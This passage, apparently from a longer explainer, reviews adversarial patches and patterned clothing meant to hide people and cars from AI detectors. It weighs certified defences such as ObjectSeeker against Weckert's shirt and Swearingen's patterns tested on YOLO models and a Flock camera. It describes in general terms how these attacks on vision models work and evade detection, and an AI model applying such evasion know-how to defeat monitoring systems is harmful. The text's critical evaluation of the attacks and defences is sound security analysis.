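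*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) gives a stronger guarantee, under which the system must output a correctly labelled box that overlaps the object and cannot just raise an alarm. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture and blacks out each side of each line in turn, which makes 120 partly covered pictures. An ordinary detector searches all of them, as well as the full picture. If someone wears a patch on the chest, blacking out everything above a line at the waist hides the patch but leaves the legs visible, so the patch cannot affect the boxes found in that picture.

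The system must then remove duplicate boxes without letting an attacker exploit this step. It deletes a box from a covered picture only if a box from the full picture contains more than 60% of it. If less than 60% of the deleted box lay outside the person, the box that contains it must also overlap the person, so a box on the person always remains. The system certifies an object if, for every allowed position of the patch, at least one covered picture without the patch yields a box that lies less than 60% outside the object.

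The next table shows the share of all objects that ObjectSeeker certified against one square patch covering 1% of the picture. The researchers set the detectors' confidence thresholds so that, without a patch, the detectors found 80% of the objects in VOC and 60% in COCO.

| Photographs and detector | Patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
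| VOC, Mask R-CNN with Swin | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| COCO, YOLOR | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO, Mask R-CNN with Swin | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

Some later certificates apply to image classifiers and others to object detectors. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems Beyond Consistent Samples* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) covers classifiers, which don't locate objects. It extends certification to pictures that earlier methods could not certify, such as ones the network mislabels, and guarantees that the system will flag every harmful patched version of a certified picture. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2025) reports provable accuracy for a YOLO-based detector against square patches anywhere in the picture.

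### What a certificate rules out

Each certified object is a counterexample to the claim that one pattern within the size limit can hide every object from every detector, since the pattern would have to hide that object too. The proof also covers patterns that nobody has designed yet, which tests with existing patches cannot do.

ObjectSeeker is an interesting counterexample only because it remains a good detector. A program that reported a person everywhere would be just as hard to fool, but useless. On ordinary VOC photographs, ObjectSeeker with YOLOR had an AP of 92.9, compared with 94.3 for YOLOR alone.

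The strong claim is about most people, however, so one counterexample can't refute it. If a system certifies a share C of the objects, a single pattern can hide at most 1 − C of them. With Mask R-CNN on VOC, the limit is 32% for a patch far from the object and 45% for one close to it, so no such patch can hide most objects from this system. For a patch on the object, the limit is about 78%, so a pattern that hides most objects remains possible. These figures cover all 20 VOC classes, not just people.

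The limit is not an estimate of how many objects a patch would hide. An object can lack a certificate because the proof is too cautious or because the patch could simply cover it. In COCO, 47% of objects are smaller than the 1% patch. Zheng and colleagues also tested both systems against an actual T-SEA patch on YOLOv3. AP rose from 32.20 to 68.50 with DetectorGuard and to 69.16 with ObjectSeeker. These results are much better than the certified shares suggest, but they are well below NutNet's 87.42, so the certified systems' guarantee comes with weaker protection against existing patches.

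Certificates provide even less evidence about the middle claim, because it concerns detectors in general and hardly any detector includes a certified defence. ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per picture, and Xiang and colleagues needed eight graphics processors and further optimisation to reduce the total time to 40 milliseconds.

The size limit also excludes many worn patterns. In the earlier example of a person 120 pixels wide, the 90-by-90-pixel patch filled 4.7% of the picture, nearly five times the 1% limit in the table. A person 16 pixels wide wears a patch well within the limit, but the proof must also allow for a 1% patch, which could cover almost the whole body. The proof also assumes a single patch, so it does not apply when two people wear one each. When Xiang and colleagues extended the method to two patches of half the size, the share certified with a patch on the object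 fell from 18.0% to 5.1%. They checked only a small sample of positions, so even the 5.1% is not fully proven.

Attackers can exceed the limits on purpose. In *Adversarial Background* (2025), Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues applied a texture to the whole scene in a simulation. This lowered a small YOLOv5's recall for people by 43 percentage points without ObjectSeeker and by 35 with it. The result doesn't contradict the proof, which doesn't cover patterns that large. An outfit printed from collar to ankle, like those of Hu and colleagues, also exceeds the 1% limit when its wearer stands close to the camera.

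## Patterned clothing and cameras in use

Unlike researchers in a laboratory trial, who know which detector they are testing, people in the street seldom know what software a camera runs. Two projects took adversarial patterns to the public in the summer of 2026. The Berlin artist Simon Weckert made a shirt meant to hide its wearer from cameras that detect people. Bill Swearingen, a security specialist from Kansas City, presented patterns for clothing and cars.

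### A shirt held up to a camera

Weckert designed his shirt, Digital Camouflage, in response to new police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, an underground station in Berlin. Koebler (2026) describes a demonstration in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*. Koebler stood in front of a camera connected to a large screen, on which a detector drew a green box with the word "PERSON". The box disappeared when Koebler held up the shirt, came back when Koebler took it away, and disappeared again when Koebler put it back.

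The box's return shows that the detector was still working and that the shirt had made the box disappear. It doesn't show how much of the effect came from the pattern, because Koebler doesn't mention a comparison with an ordinary shirt. In the printed trial by Hu and colleagues, a shirt with random colours rarely hid its wearer, so covering the chest probably doesn't fully explain the effect. But a shirt held at arm's length can cover more of the body than a worn one. It also hangs almost flat and faces the camera, much like the posters of Wu and colleagues, which worked against one detector that their shirts didn't.

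In Weckert's own footage from *Digital Camouflage* (2026), the detector marks every passer-by except the person in the shirt. The passers-by are a partial control because they show that the detector could find people in that scene, but none of them wears a similar shirt with a harmless pattern. Weckert also chose which footage to publish. He filmed at Kottbusser Tor, but the detector was a generic open-source YOLO, not the police system.

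Neither Koebler nor Weckert names the YOLO version. Weckert trained the pattern with the open-source software of Hu and colleagues, whose study used YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, but he doesn't say whether he kept those versions or used a newer one. The version matters because the large recent YOLO networks were among the most resistant in digital tests.

Weckert writes that "no pattern can defeat every system under every condition", and that results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting. He told Koebler that he knows the shirt works on YOLO but can't be sure about the cameras at Kottbusser Tor, because the police won't say which algorithm they use. Reuter (2026) also reports in *Künstler verwirrt KI-Überwachung mit Hypnose-Shirt* that no outsider knows whether the shirt works there.

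Other descriptions make stronger claims. *Digital Camouflage* (2026), on the website CreativeApplications.Net, calls the wearer "in effect, invisible to the machine". Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* describes the shirt as undetectable by AI video systems. Both name YOLO as the system Weckert used, but neither mentions a test on another detector.

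A piece of fabric defeats a well-known detector of the same general kind as the Berlin system, so Weckert asks how much a city should trust a system that nobody can test in public. That is a fair argument for testing the system, but it isn't evidence that the system has the same weakness, since a printed shirt that works on one detector can fail completely on another.

### A new pattern for every YOLO

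Weckert plans to release his patterns like seasonal fashion. "Every time there's a new YOLO, a new pattern will come out," he told Koebler. The plan requires only that each version has some pattern that defeats it. He wouldn't need to release new patterns if one defeated every version.

Weckert doesn't seem to count on the old pattern working on new versions, but his plan doesn't prove that it fails on them. He reports no test of that, and digital patches often do transfer within the YOLO family. He may just want each edition to work as well as possible, and the comparison with summer and winter collections is partly a joke.

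If patterns didn't transfer between detectors, a wearer would have to know which version a camera runs. The latest pattern might be the wrong one, because cameras don't all change their software when a new YOLO appears. If ten versions were equally common and each pattern worked on only one of them, a shirt would work on a tenth of the cameras. Even knowing the version might not be enough, since a company can train the same design on its own photographs, and new weights alone can weaken a patch.

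According to Reuter, critics say such tricks work only briefly, because companies train their software on the patterns, and that they give people a false sense of security. Face recognition systems similarly struggled with masks at first during the pandemic and then improved. Reuter doesn't report that any company has retrained a detector against Weckert's shirt, but the concern is plausible because retrained patch-finding programs did far better on unfamiliar patches in experiments by Zheng and colleagues.

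### Eleven networks and three tasks

Swearingen unveiled his project, noRecognition, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas on 7 August 2026. According to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), he had run 31.7 million digital tests to find patterns that confuse several models at once. He claims less than most of the coverage does. He says he has beaten every model he tested, so "beating a single model is a solved problem for me", but he is still looking for "one pattern that works across many models at once".

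Cluley (2026) reports in *An "invisible" car?* that the system has been tested against 11 open-source detection algorithms and, according to Swearingen, fools all of them. Taken with the other statement, this must mean that each algorithm has been fooled by at least one pattern, not that a single pattern has fooled all 11.

The fullest technical account, hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), is second-hand. It lists networks for three different tasks:

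| Task | Networks | What the patterns are meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Find people | YOLOv8n, YOLOv5s, two versions of SSD, and a YOLOv5 taken from the firmware of commercial cameras | Remove the person's box or move it |
| Find faces | InsightFace, FaceNet-MTCNN, MTCNN, RetinaFace | Prevent a face from being found |
| Recognise a face | ArcFace, FaceNet | Make the face match someone else |

Only five of the 11 networks detect people, and all five are one-stage detectors from the YOLO and SSD families. The list contains no two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN and no transformer detector. Even if one pattern beat all five, that would not show that it works on the kinds of detector where transfer has varied most.

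A pattern counts as hiding a person only if the detector draws no person box. This is stricter than the usual attack success rate, which also counts people whose box fits badly. In digital simulations with people not used in the optimisation, patterns covering a whole garment succeeded in 61.7% of evaluations (148 of 240) on the detector from the camera firmware and 90% on the ordinary YOLOv5s. If the evaluations were independent, sampling error would put the true rate on the firmware detector between about 55% and 68%. The range is probably wider, because several evaluations may show the same person from different angles.

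These figures don't measure transfer, because Swearingen had the firmware detector's weights and hamradio.my describes the attack as aimed at those specific weights. It is also unclear whether the same pattern produced both figures. If it did, the 28-percentage-point gap would be another sign that detectors with the same basic design can respond quite differently after different training.

The method subtracts the success rate of a control, a solid black garment of the same size and shape, from the pattern's success rate. A single colour is a weak basis for comparison because detectors react differently to different shades. Hamradio.my doesn't give the black garment's rate for either result, so how much the pattern itself contributes is unknown.

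According to the same account, folds in the fabric can undo the effect, a pattern loses its fine detail at 50 metres, and visible prints do not work against thermal cameras. It gives no success rate for printed clothes on people. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) also says Swearingen's material barely explains how the patterns work.

Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns offline so that camera makers can't train on them. This may keep them effective, but it also prevents outsiders from testing them. Fast Company Middle East reports that each garment in the first limited run will carry a pattern generated for a single person. A test of one garment would then be weak evidence about another, and the garments wouldn't share one pattern.

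### A wrapped car and a Flock camera

In his best-known test, for the Def Con demonstration, Swearingen and the YouTube channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a live Flock camera. Flock sells cameras, mostly to US police departments, that photograph passing vehicles and read their number plates. Cluley reports that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said, though he added that the wheels had been a challenge.

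This goes further than Weckert's demonstration in one respect, because it targeted a working commercial product. But Cluley doesn't say how many passes the car made, or mention anyone driving an unwrapped car, or one with an ordinary printed wrap, past the same camera. That comparison matters because these cameras also make mistakes with ordinary cars. Jalopnik cites a report from Roseville, California, that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. Misreading a plate isn't the same as missing a car, though, so this figure can't serve as the baseline.

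A few successes also leave a wide range of possible success rates. If a pattern works on all of n independent passes, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence range for its true success rate is

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a pattern works on every pass, the lowest success rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is 5% after one pass, 74% after ten and 86% after 20. A single unlogged pass is therefore compatible with a pattern that usually fails. Ten passes on the same afternoon would still be weak evidence about other distances, weather or cameras. TechSpot reported that Donut Media planned to release a video of the test, but a video made for an audience is not a count of all attempts.

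The demonstration doesn't show whether the clothes work either. A car is rigid and the wrap covers most of it, while a shirt folds and leaves the head and legs visible. Detecting vehicles and plates is also a different task from detecting people.

Jalopnik went well beyond the tests when it reasoned that because the patterns had defeated 11 open-source algorithms, they could fool Flock cameras, Axon's body-worn cameras and devices running Clearview AI's face recognition. The firmware detector in the list above may well be Flock's, since rawveg (2026) reports in *The Camouflage Hoodie* that Swearingen examined a YOLOv5 model file from Flock's cameras. But the list names no network belonging to Axon or Clearview AI, and a success against ArcFace does not show that the patterns would fool Clearview's product.

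The accounts by Koebler, Reuter, Cluley and Jalopnik cite no independent test of either project's patterns on a commercial camera. They quote no response from Flock, Axon, Clearview AI or the maker of the Berlin system, whose name the authorities keep secret. Such tests or statements may exist elsewhere. Without them, the evidence about commercial cameras is mainly one demonstration by the pattern's own designer.

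Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) raises the concern that such clothing is mostly "security theater" and argues that there is no reason to trust it without serious testing. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) had already criticised academic researchers, including Wu and colleagues, for public statements that suggested broader use than their physical tests supported, and warned of the danger to people who rely on such statements. What the tests support matters in practice, because 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for Swearingen's garments by 4 September 2026, according to rawveg.

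### Finding a person and recognising a face

Press reports often treat person detection and face recognition as one technology. Swearingen discussed them as different problems on Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. A person detector only reports that somebody is there. Face recognition identifies who it is, and needs at least two steps. First a face detector finds the face. Then a second network turns the cropped face into a list of numbers, for example 128 of them in FaceNet. A common rule declares two photographs to be of the same person if

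$$\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert} > t$$

where u and v are the two lists and t is a threshold. The left side measures how closely the lists point in the same direction and is at most 1.

A pattern on the chest lies outside the cropped face, so it can't change u. It could still prevent recognition by hiding the wearer from a person detector, if the system searches for faces only inside the boxes that detector draws. If the system searches the whole picture for faces, it can still identify someone whom the person detector missed. A system may also fail to recognise a face but still record that a person walked past.

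Weckert tested only whether YOLO finds a person, and Swearingen's results on ArcFace and FaceNet cover only face recognition. Neither set of results is evidence of whether a pattern would work on the other task.

### From a missed frame to a missed person

A camera records a passer-by in many frames. Suppose a pattern hides the wearer in 61.7% of frames, the rate in Swearingen's simulation, and the system examines ten of them. If the frames were independent, the chance of escaping detection in all ten would be 0.617 to the tenth power, or 0.8%. If all ten frames always gave the same result, the chance would be 61.7%. The real chance lies between these figures, because neighbouring frames look alike but the wearer turns and the fabric moves.

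The importance of a single detection depends on how the software uses it. Some systems link boxes from frame to frame into a track and can bridge short gaps, so a person who goes undetected for a second may keep the same track. Others raise an alarm only after several detections in a row, which would help the wearer. Demonstrations like Koebler's, in which a box disappears from a screen, do not show either kind of later processing. The Berlin software is supposed to recognise behaviour such as fighting or lying on the ground, and its makers have not disclosed whether it depends on person boxes.

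The patterns also leave the recording intact, as Cluley and TechSpot both point out, so someone who watches the footage still sees the person or the car. A missed detection can keep an event out of an automatic log or search, but an investigator who knows the time and place can still watch the video. A brightly patterned shirt is also easy for a human to follow from one camera to the next.
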